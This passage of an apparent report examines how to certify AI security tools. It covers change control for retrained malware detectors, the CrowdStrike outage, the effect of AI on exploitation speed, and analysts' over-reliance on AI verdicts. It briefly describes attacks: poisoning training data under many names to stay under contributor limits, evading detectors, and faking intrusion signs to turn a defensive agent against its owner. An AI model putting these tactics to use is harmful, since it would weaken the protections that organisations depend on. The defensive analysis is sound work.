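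| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | The vendor sends it to the laboratory for review, and the certification body may update the certificate |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | The vendor sends it for re-evaluation and may release it in the meantime |

This removes much of the delay in fixing critical vulnerabilities. If a vulnerability isn't critical but fixing it requires a major change, the fix still has to go through the ordinary review.

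Under the scheme, the certificate that is easiest to keep through retraining is one with no information about detection. The European Commission defines a minor change as one that does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate. If version 7.2's certificate covers only signed updates, encryption, access control and logging, a new model affects none of these, and the vendor can retrain as often as it likes. If the certificate also covers a 98% detection rate, every new model may fall below that rate, and monthly retraining would mean monthly re-evaluation. The vendor could try to have retraining accepted in advance as a minor change, but the Commission also warns that many minor changes can together amount to a major one, and nobody has said how many daily rule sets that would take.

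The FAA similarly classes a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. When developers change aircraft software, they use the links between requirements, code and tests to find what the change affects, and they repeat only the affected tests. If someone corrects one condition in the thrust reverser command, most of the earlier evidence remains valid. But retraining can adjust every weight in a model at once. Engineers then can't tell which old test results still hold, so they have to repeat every test.

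Aviation does have one product that changes about as often as a detection model. Airlines load a new navigation database, with current runways, routes and radio frequencies, every 28 days. The authorities approve the supplier's process for collecting, checking and delivering the data, under a standard called DO-200B, instead of evaluating each edition. This works because the supplier can check each entry, such as a runway's length, against an official publication that gives the correct value. The vendor of a detection model has no such reference for checking a new model's verdicts on files that nobody has seen yet.

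Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new product, so the manufacturer has to assess its conformity again, although Orrick notes that it need not repeat tests on unaffected parts. Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance* defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the product goes on the market, that affects its compliance with the essential security requirements or alters its intended purpose. For software updates, the criteria in the Commission's guidance are whether the update introduces new threat vectors, enables new attack scenarios or materially alters the risk, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

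Security patches that don't change the product's purpose will rarely meet that test, so the act largely avoids the patch dilemma. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final text for this reason. It had worried that routine fixes would trigger disproportionate work.

It would also allow most retraining. A recital in Springlex's copy focuses on changes that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment and that may violate the essential requirements. A vendor can make monthly retraining a foreseen change by including it in that assessment. The requirements don't specify a detection rate, so a new model that catches less malware doesn't violate them.

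### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical device regulators have faced the same problem with AI software, such as programs that check brain scans for signs of a stroke. In 2022 the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. A manufacturer that follows the plan can make the changes in it without a new application. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, the plan should contain three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends keeping them few and specific enough to test.

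A plan of this type for the malware detector might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | Retrain the same model design every month; change rules every day |
| Changes that need a new evaluation | A new model design, new file types, new automatic actions, a different threshold |
| Training data | Record where every file came from; take no more than 1% of the harmless examples from any one outside contributor |
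| Test of each new model | 10,000 malicious files that first appeared in the past 30 days and a million harmless ones; at least 98% detection and at most 0.1% false alarms |
| Check for lost detections | The new model misses at most 0.2% of the malicious files that the old one caught |
| Test of each rule set | Load and run every rule on every supported version of Windows |
| Release | 1% of machines, then 10%, then all, with an automatic stop if machines crash or alarms surge |

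The laboratory should keep the test files and limit the number of attempts. Suppose that a model that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor could submit 20 such models, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

With three attempts a month, it would be 14%.

This plan would give customers much better evidence than a certificate for a nine-month-old model. But it borrows an arrangement that the FDA designed for diseases, which do not change in response to a hospital's software. An adaptive attacker can exploit several parts of the plan.

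One weakness is that the monthly test uses malware that other people have already found. It measures drift, so a detector can pass it and still be easy to evade. Testing resistance to evasion properly takes far longer. In the attack described earlier, three specialists spent 20 days trying to disguise 50 programs. Repeating it every month would take up nearly all of their working days. The vendor could rerun an automated attack on each model and bring in the specialists once or twice a year, but it would then release most models without human testing.

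Attackers can also exploit the training data. In the poisoning attack described earlier, the attacker could submit the files under many names, keeping each name below the 1% limit. The new model could still pass every test in the plan, and the approved procedure would then deliver it to all customers.

Attackers can also look for methods that the plan doesn't cover. If criminals start hiding malware in a file type that the detector doesn't read, the vendor must quickly make a change that the plan excludes. A sensible plan would allow an emergency release while the re-evaluation is under way, as EUCC does for critical vulnerabilities. Publishing the plan would help buyers judge it but would also show attackers which changes require the slower procedure.

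Even the staged release has drawbacks. If it takes 24 hours, most customers wait up to a day for a rule against an attack that is already spreading. Attackers can also buy a copy that receives updates early and study the new rule before most customers have it. Vendors have therefore had a good reason to send rules to everyone at once.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file containing two new detection rules to Windows machines running its Falcon detector. Machines that received the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had failed by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Withdrawing the file didn't fix the machines that kept crashing, and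 technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

The faulty update was a small data file of rules about how Windows programs communicate with each other. The fault had nothing to do with machine learning, since CrowdStrike ships its AI models only with full releases of the detector's program.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, explains the error. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never looked for the missing value. One of the new rules specified a value for that field, so the program tried to read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows, the whole machine crashed.

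Several checks could have caught this. The developers had tested the rule type in March, but only with rules that accepted anything in the last field. An automatic validator passed the new rules because it was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike relied on the validator and the success of earlier rules, and did not try the new ones on real machines first. Customers who had chosen to run an older release of the program still received the file, because that setting did not apply to rule files.

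Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the program check the length of its list, and improved the validator. The company also began testing each new set of rules more thoroughly and releasing it in stages, gave customers control over when they receive rules, and hired two outside firms to review its code and quality process.

Microsoft had certified each release of the Falcon program under its scheme for Windows drivers. The faulty code had been in the program since February, but the scheme didn't cover the file that triggered it. The case also shows that the size of an update is a poor guide to its danger. The file's two extra rules would hardly count as a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under EUCC, if the rules were outside the evaluated part, the vendor would have had five working days to report the file, which did its damage within 78 minutes.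 Releasing it to 1% of machines would have crashed roughly 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

### When the product stays the same and the certificate still loses its value

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that a certificate can lose its value even when nobody changes the product, because AI agents have made attacks so much cheaper. The paper is about the Cyber Resilience Act and ordinary software flaws rather than malware that evades a detector. Its author works at Alias Robotics, which sells security software for robots. He argues that the act makes sense only if four premises about vulnerabilities hold.

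His first premise is that finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human effort. The evidence against it is modest. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, the best AI systems succeeded only about 20% of the time, but they also found 34 previously unknown flaws. In another experiment, an agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. Even a tool that usually fails can find more flaws than a vendor's staff can handle if it is cheap enough to run all day.

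The second is that someone can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale. The act forbids selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which protects buyers only if unknown flaws are likely to stay unknown for a while. In the final of a US government contest in 2025, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, at about $152 per task. A product could therefore have a publicly known flaw within a week of passing its assessment.

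The third premise is that exploitation is a distinct event that somebody can notice. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Mayoral-Vilches argues that if automated tools attack every exposed product all the time, manufacturers will have evidence of exploitation either everywhere or nowhere. This is mostly a prediction, and he offers much less data for it than he does on the other premises.

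The fourth is that fixes keep pace with discovery. He uses the Zero Day Clock, a public collection of 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits. For flaws published in 2018, the median time from publication to the first known exploit was 771 days. The median fell to 68 days for 2021, 5.3 days for 2023 and zero for 2025. A vendor that ships fixes once a month would be too late for at least half of the exploited flaws published in 2025.

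He then divides the act's rules into those that bend and those that break. A rule bends if regulators can rescue it by interpreting it differently. The rules on handling vulnerabilities bend, because when AI finds more flaws than anyone can fix, a manufacturer can still comply by deciding carefully which to fix first and recording why. A rule breaks if following it perfectly no longer achieves its purpose. He argues that the one-off conformity assessment and the substantial modification test both break, because a new hacking tool does not modify any product and so never triggers a new assessment.

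The figures for time to exploit are less reliable than they look. They cover only flaws that somebody exploited, which are now less than 1% of the total, according to the paper. They also exaggerate the trend. By the date of the data, 1 July 2026, a flaw published in 2025 was at most 546 days old, so a median of 771 days was impossible for that year. Slow exploits of recent flaws will appear later and raise the figures for those years. Mayoral-Vilches found a similar decline in the EU's vulnerability database but acknowledges that 99.8% of those records also appear in an American catalogue, so the European data aren't independent confirmation. He also accepts that most of the decline came before capable AI agents existed. Exploitation is fast enough to be a problem for a monthly patch cycle, but these data don't show that AI is the cause.

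His claim that vendors can no longer tell which vulnerabilities to fix first has a similar weakness. Among exploited vulnerabilities, those with higher scores on EPSS, a standard forecast of exploitation, were exploited slightly later. But EPSS is mainly meant to separate the few vulnerabilities that attackers will exploit from the great majority that they won't, and a sample of only exploited vulnerabilities can't show whether it does.

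The act requires manufacturers to test their products throughout the support period, which is normally at least five years. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, they can't just repeat the same tests mechanically and must review whether new threats require new ones. Mayoral-Vilches therefore overstates the legal argument when he writes that the act has no mechanism for taking attackers' growing ability into account. EUCC goes further than the act and provides for re-assessing an unchanged product when the threats around it have changed. The laboratory concentrates on the vulnerability analysis, and the certification body then confirms, extends or withdraws the certificate. But somebody has to request the re-assessment, and a vendor that expects a bad result has little reason to do so. Mayoral-Vilches is therefore right that a better attack tool doesn't automatically trigger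 a re-assessment.

His remedy is to certify that an AI agent continuously defends the product by attacking it with current tools and fixing the weaknesses it finds. He tested this on two robots, using his company's product. An attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% against a defended one. For a robotic lawn mower, the figures were 75% and 8%. The defended robots also had a firewall and other conventional protections, so the comparison doesn't show how much the AI contributed. The paper describes the same attacking agent in both conditions, not one that had studied the defence. The earlier retests of AI defences give good reason to expect the defence to do worse against an attacker who had studied it.

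### Certifying the pipeline, the core or the argument

If evaluators can't examine every version, one option is to examine the vendor's update pipeline, which changes less often. The pipeline is the system for collecting data and for training, testing and releasing models. Navigation databases, the FDA's plans and EUCC's patching procedure all work roughly this way. An assessor could have found the gaps at CrowdStrike by asking which updates skipped the staged release. But a careful process can still produce a poor detector, so approval should depend on regular results from tests that the vendor doesn't control.

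Another option is to certify only a small, stable core, made up of the parts that load updates, check signatures, restore the previous version and limit what the rest of the product can do. Evaluators could require, for example, that no badly formed rule file can crash the machine, and test this with millions of damaged files. For a response agent, the core could prevent the AI from disabling more than five accounts an hour without a person's approval, even if the vendor changed the language model. Evaluators can check such requirements, and a certificate for the core would remain valid through most retraining. The core would limit the harm a bad update could do, but the certificate would not cover detection, which is what customers buy the product for.

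The third approach is to maintain an assurance case for the whole product, which is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the detector, the main claim might be that it is good enough for office laptops. This would be supported by claims about detection, false alarms, resistance to evasion and safe updates, each with its own tests and assumptions. When the vendor retrains the model, reviewers can see from the case that the evidence for detection and evasion is out of date and those tests need repeating, while the evidence for signature checking remains valid.

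Researchers have partly automated this work for robots and other autonomous systems. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues prepared part of the assurance case before release and had the software complete it in operation. Their example was an underwater vehicle that changes its speed and switches sensors on and off as conditions change. Before adopting a new configuration, the vehicle checks mathematically that it will still take at least 20 good measurements for every 10 metres travelled and stay within its energy limit, then adds the result to the assurance case. If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

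*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent design that covers development, operation and later changes. Each claim is labelled with the estimated cost of renewing its evidence, and monitors reopen a claim if confidence in it falls below a set level, such as 0.95. The team has so far built only the development stage, which they demonstrated on a scenario in which a robot inspects a nuclear store. One of the two verification tools updates the argument automatically, but people still have to link the other's results by hand.

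These methods work best when software can measure or calculate what the claim is about. Software can count the underwater vehicle's measurements, but not the attacks a detector has missed. An automatically regenerated case could therefore include new evidence about false alarms, crashes and signatures every day, while its claim about adaptive attackers still relied on a test from months earlier. Dating each piece of evidence would at least make this visible. The vehicle can also stop when its argument fails, but stopping a detector leaves the laptop unprotected, so the vendor would have to return to an earlier model and accept its known weaknesses.

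*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes a useful measure called invalidation latency. Applied to a certificate, it would be the time between the failure of an assumption and when everyone relying on the certificate learns of it. If the vendor replaces the model on 1 March and the certification body records this on 1 June, the latency is three months. A certifier could set a maximum for each kind of change, perhaps an hour for a rule file that crashes machines and a day for a new model that fails its detection test. Latency is harder to measure for evasion, because it starts when an attacker first gets past the detector, and the vendor may not find out when that was.

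## Operators who rely too much on the tool

The fifth premise of the aviation argument is that operators catch a known share of a system's errors. AI security products that leave the final decision to a person also depend on this premise. A screening officer is supposed to notice a knife that the X-ray software missed, and an analyst to dismiss a false alert about an administrator's routine work. Before a certifier can give a product credit for this human check, somebody has to measure what share of the tool's errors operators catch. The few existing measurements suggest that seeing the tool's verdict makes people worse at catching some of these errors.

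### Trusting a tool too much or too little

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following a tool's output or failing to question it when an attentive person would have caught the error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission.

An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, for example by disabling the account of an employee who did nothing wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which was highly automated and shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A general quoted by Breaking Defense described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic".

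An error of omission happens when the operator misses something because the tool did not flag it. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver was watching a film. In a security operations centre, an analyst might never open the logs of a server that the detector has not flagged.

Analysts who leave the easy cases to a tool get less practice, and over time may do worse on the hard ones. Direct evidence from security work is scarce, but *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who used generative AI did better in practice sessions, but did 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it.

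People can also trust a tool too little. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* calls over-reliance "misuse" and neglecting a useful tool "disuse". False alarms commonly cause disuse. When just under 1% of alerts are true, as in the base-rate example, an analyst has good reason to doubt each one. Distrust can be as deadly as over-reliance. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing.

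### When the tool and the operator miss the same attacks

The chance that an attack gets past both the tool and the operator is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{tool misses}) \times P(\text{operator misses} \mid \text{tool misses})$$

where the last factor is the operator's miss rate on the attacks that the tool has missed. Suppose that the tool misses 5% of attacks and an operator working without it misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of attacks pass both. But if the lack of an alert reassures operators, so that they miss 80% of what the tool leaves unflagged, 4% pass. Out of 10,000 attacks, that is 400 instead of 100.

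An adaptive attacker with a private copy of the tool can test attacks on it and send only those it misses. The tool's 95% detection rate then gives no protection, and only the operator can catch the attacks.

| Arrangement | Ordinary attacks that succeed | Attacks chosen to pass the tool that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator without a tool | 20% | 20% |
| Both check everything, with independent errors | 1% | 20% |
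| Both check everything, and the operator over-relies | 4% | 80% |
| Operator sees only alerts and accepts them all | 5% | 100% |
| Operator sees only alerts and wrongly dismisses 20% of the true ones | 24% | 100% |

When an operator relies too much on the tool, it reduces the success rate of ordinary attacks from 20% to 4% but raises that of adaptive attacks from 20% to 80%. The 20% figure for adaptive attacks is probably too low, because the attacks that software misses are often hard for people to detect too.

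The last two rows are closest to a typical security operations centre, where hardly anyone looks at events the tool did not flag. Analysts who see only alerts can remove false alarms but can't raise the detection rate, and each true alert they dismiss lowers it. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which analysts judge 90% of real attacks correctly. When they review every alert instead of about an eighth, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

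### Why attention fades

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on over-reliance in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. An analyst with hundreds of alerts waiting works under these conditions. The problem affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't overcome it. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias either, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these results to how people divide their attention, so a manager can't solve the problem just by telling staff to be careful.

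People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Some of these misses may have been hasty answers, since people in a later experiment caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last response.

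Professionals show the same effect. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that expert readers missed 30% of breast cancers when these were as rare as in normal screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when they were common.

A good detection tool makes officers more likely to miss the weapons it doesn't flag. If X-ray software flags 95% of weapons, the unflagged bags contain only a twentieth of the weapons, so an officer who checks those bags will hardly ever find one. An attacker can also choose an unusual weapon, which officers are more likely to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

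### Experiments with security analysts

The most informative experiment on security work is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft product that judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing. Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and gave each 25 real emails to classify. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a control group of 52 did not. A third group got the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know that an agent was involved.

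The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For instance, he attached a "not malicious" verdict with a plausible explanation to a malicious email. Each analyst's queue contained one such false clearance and one false alarm.

| Agent's verdict | Error rate of analysts who saw it | Error rate of control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% |
| Not malicious, correct | 14% | 35% |
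| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The agent helped most with harmless emails, where the error rate fell from 35% to 14%. When the agent called an email malicious, rightly or wrongly, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. But when it wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Bono had told the analysts that about one in 20 of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts was wrong.

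Each analyst saw only one wrong clearance, so the comparison is based on roughly 26 misses among 56 people and 9 among 52. That is enough to rule out chance, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Bono also created the wrong clearances from emails that the agent had classified correctly. The agent's real mistakes probably involve better disguised emails, which people would miss more often.

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't look at the emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. The product already works this way. This saves a lot of time, since most reported emails are harmless. But the analysts who saw a wrong clearance still caught the attack 54% of the time. If the agent catches 80% of attacks, as the experiment assumed, analysts who review everything would catch

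$$0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.54 \approx 81\%$$

of them, compared with 70% if they review only what the agent flags. The control group caught 79%. Under the arrangement that Bono recommends, an attacker who finds an email that the agent clears has also got past the analysts.

Other experiments had more favourable results for people working with AI. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 24 people with a computer science background, none of them professional analysts, could find intrusions in network data. They caught 59% of the intrusions alone, the language model caught 50% alone, and together they caught 75%. If their errors had been independent and the people had acted on every intrusion that either had spotted, they would have caught 79%. Across this task and a similar one on phishing, participants corrected a mistake after good advice in 28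 cases, gave up a right answer after bad advice in eight, and ignored good advice in 14. In the phishing task, a confidently worded answer raised the odds that they would follow it nearly fivefold. The samples were tiny, and each person judged only two network records with the model's help.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts who used a commercial AI agent investigated alerts 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately. The study covered only alerts that had already been escalated, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). It therefore couldn't show how analysts treat alerts the agent has cleared, which is where Bono found the problem.

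Field data show what analysts normally do, but not whether they are right. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Analysts reused its output in their final report in more than 90% of cases. They might have checked the output and found nothing to change, or they might have stopped checking. The researchers observed real tickets and did not plant errors, so the reuse rate doesn't show which happened.

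Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies but not in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker effects or none. This is a fair criticism of the older evidence, but Bono paid professional analysts partly by results, and the effect was still large.

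### Making operators check

Explaining the tool's verdicts can make over-reliance worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A screenshot of the log entry behind a verdict is easier to check than a fluent paragraph about "typical behaviour". Banstola and colleagues designed their assistant to present evidence in the format that analysts already used, and found that this made analysts much more willing to use the assistant.

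The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. A certifier could therefore compare the number of steps needed to overrule the tool's verdict with the number needed to accept it.

Another remedy is to have operators judge an alert before they see the tool's verdict. This reduces over-reliance because their first judgement is independent of the tool. It also loses much of the time the tool saves, so a busy team could do it only for a sample of alerts.

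Changing the interface may only shift how much people trust the tool in general. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside security, the AI was right in 75% of trials. With one version of the interface, people followed correct advice more often (77% of the time, up from 68%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35%, down from 44%). Across all versions, people overrode correct advice about twice as many times as wrong advice, so they would have done better by always following the AI. A certifier should test an interface with both correct and wrong verdicts, because a change that reduces over-reliance can also make operators ignore correct verdicts more often.

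### What aviation and EU rules require

Aviation regulators address operator error through the design of the flight deck. EASA's rule CS 25.1302 requires equipment that trained crews can use safely for all its intended tasks. Its behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, it must also let the crew manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make with it. Manufacturers demonstrate compliance partly by watching pilots work in mock-ups, simulators and test flights.

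The rule does not specify what share of errors a crew must catch, and relies on tests that expose the worst design mistakes. It addresses unintentional errors made with instruments that are not designed to deceive, whereas an opponent designs a phishing email or a disguised weapon to mislead the operator.

EASA's concept paper classifies AI applications into levels by how much authority the human keeps. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. The security products in this report are only roughly equivalent to the applications the paper classifies.

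| AI level | Division of authority | Comparable security product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system informs or advises, and the person decides | Software that ranks alerts |
| 2 | The system and the person share the work, and the person can step in | An agent that cuts off laptops while an analyst watches |
| 3 | The system decides and acts with little or no supervision | A spoof detector that keeps a gate locked |

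The guidance on human factors covers how the system explains its output, how it and the crew communicate, and how they recover from errors. Applicants should also guard against over-reliance and assess whether users might lose skills. It makes sense to ask the vendor of a security tool about these points, though the answers won't produce a number either.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, given that Bono's analysts knew the agent's error rate and Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions didn't prevent the bias.

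Article 14 doesn't apply to most of the tools discussed here, because of the AI Act's exclusion for cybersecurity components. It does apply to software that identifies people at a distance, such as camera systems that look for wanted persons. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The two confirmations are less reliable than they seem if both people have already seen the software's answer. Airport screening equipment comes under aviation security law instead. The AI Act only requires the Commission to take Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI in such equipment.

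### Fictional threats in X-ray images

Airports can measure operators at work with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine's software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The officer doesn't know which images contain an added threat. If the officer raises the alarm, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional, and the officer checks the real bag as usual. If the officer lets the bag through, the software displays a message that the officer missed the threat. Under EU rules, work with this system can count towards the image training that officers have to repeat.

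Showing officers fictional threats makes threats less rare, which should keep officers more alert, and it allows their miss rate to be measured. If an officer catches 85 of 100 fictional threats, the true detection rate probably lies between 78% and 92%. Combining the results of 50 such officers would narrow the range to about one percentage point either side of 85%.

The result applies only to threats like those in the image library. In a recent laboratory experiment, inserting known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them reduced misses of rare targets. But the benefit depended on how often each kind of target appeared among the insertions and carried over only partly to other kinds. Officers can also learn to recognise images that the software reuses. An airport therefore has to keep adding new types of threat to the library.

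On machines with detection software, some of the fictional weapons should appear without an alarm box around them. If they all have a box, the results show how well officers respond to alarms, but not whether they would notice a weapon that the software had missed.

### Planting attacks in a security operations centre

A security operations centre could copy this most easily for phishing, because an email is self-contained, like an X-ray image, and Bono's experiment already shows how to do it. The centre would add known phishing emails to the queue, some with the tool's correct verdict, some with a false clearance and some with no verdict. Comparing the last two groups would show how much a false clearance increases misses at that site. Seven analysts who each judged four falsely cleared emails a month would produce 168 results in six months. If they missed 30%, the margin of error would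 be about seven percentage points either way.

Network intrusions are much harder to fake. An analyst who investigates an alert may search the logs, look up the device and phone its owner. If the supporting evidence is missing, the analyst will soon realise that the alert is a test. To prevent this, the centre would have to stage a real but harmless attack on its own network, which takes far more work than adding a picture to an image. It would also have to stop the exercise before anyone shut down a working server.

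The comparison with airports has a more basic limit. An airport officer looks at the image of every bag, including those the software hasn't flagged, but no analyst looks at 10 million network events a day. If the detector misses a staged attack, the exercise measures only whether threat hunters happen to find it. That is worth knowing, but estimating how often they do takes many exercises.

Attackers could also exploit the tests. Analysts who expect a test may hesitate over a real attack, so they have to treat each case as real until the system marks it as a test. The list of planted cases needs strong protection because an intruder could make a real attack look like an exercise by adding an entry to it.

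These obstacles are manageable for phishing, and a centre could start with a few planted emails a week. For intrusions, occasional staged attacks are more realistic than a steady supply.

### Products that act before anyone can intervene

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, argues that defences on vehicles and military equipment will have to act without a human operator. There are too few experts to watch every machine, malware may block or fake the connection to a remote control centre, and an attack on a moving car may require a response within seconds. He accepts that such an agent could damage the systems it is meant to protect, and that this risk has to be weighed against the harm of doing nothing.

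In office networks, operators usually rely too much on the tool because of the volume of alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that investigates alerts and closes those it classifies as harmless. On 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack, it passed 18.4% to analysts and had a false negative rate of 3.1%, down from 40.4% before the system was improved. Analysts would not normally see the attacks it wrongly closed. Ndichu and colleagues concluded from their survey that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

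For these products, a certifier can't count on an operator to catch errors and has to test the action itself. Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme has developed a way of doing so. QinetiQ, a defence contractor, describes how it independently evaluated defensive agents that three other companies had trained. The agents defended a simulated military communications network, first in a simple simulation and then, for the best performer, in a more realistic one. QinetiQ judged them by whether the network's users could still carry out their missions, and compared:

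- the network with no attack and no defence;
- the damage done by two types of automated attacker;
- how well the agent restored the network after an attack;
- any harm the agent did when there was no attack;
- its performance in different scenarios.

The test without an attack is especially useful for commercial products. If a detector raises 10,000 false alerts a day, sending them to analysts is a nuisance, but having an agent disconnect a machine each time would stop the company from operating. Measuring completed missions also puts missed attacks and false alarms on the same scale, since a hospital can't admit patients when its computers are down, whether an attacker or the defensive agent took them down.

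The programme is still at an early stage. Agents behaved differently in the more realistic environment, partly because the two simulations were set up differently. QinetiQ lists acceptance criteria and cooperation between agents and human operators as unfinished work. Its public account gives no scores and doesn't mention an attacker that studies the defensive agent and turns it against its owner. Such an attacker could fake signs of a break-in on a hospital's main server so that the agent shuts the server down. A certifier should test for this attack.

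Some actions are much easier to undo than others. Software can restore a quarantined file in seconds, but it can't recover a wiped disk without a backup. A certificate could allow a product to take reversible actions on its own and require approval for the rest. Analysts who approve those actions may also rely too much on the product, so the evaluator would need to include some harmful actions among the proposals and record how many the analysts approve.

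### Certifying the operator and the tool together

If an attack's chance of success depends on both the tool and the operator, a certificate for the tool alone leaves out the operator's effect. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) makes a similar case about engineers who use AI to look for hazards. Siddique argues that the same tool can improve or degrade the work depending on how people use it, and that certifiers should approve the workflow. In his model, people who read the AI's list of hazards first tend to think within its limits, while people who make their own list first do not. The theory fits Bono's results, but Siddique's figures for the size of the effect are estimates.

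ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper on autonomous weapons, points out that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. A customer can train staff but usually can't redesign the screen or change how confidently the tool words its verdicts. The vendor can change both before the product is certified.

The main objection is that staff differ from site to site. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave the same identification task to people at the US Military Academy and members of the public, and found that people switched to wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than more experienced colleagues, probably because junior staff handle more phishing reports.

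The same staff can also check the tool less over time. In the case study in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts at first checked all of an assistant's suggestions by hand. As it proved accurate, they began to step in only when necessary. An evaluation with analysts new to the tool would therefore overstate how well the human check would work a few months later.

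To handle differences between crews, aviation authorities approve an aircraft after tests with a sample of pilots, and separately license each pilot to fly that type. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users of AI systems, but security analysts have no equivalent licence, and few employers could wait for one.

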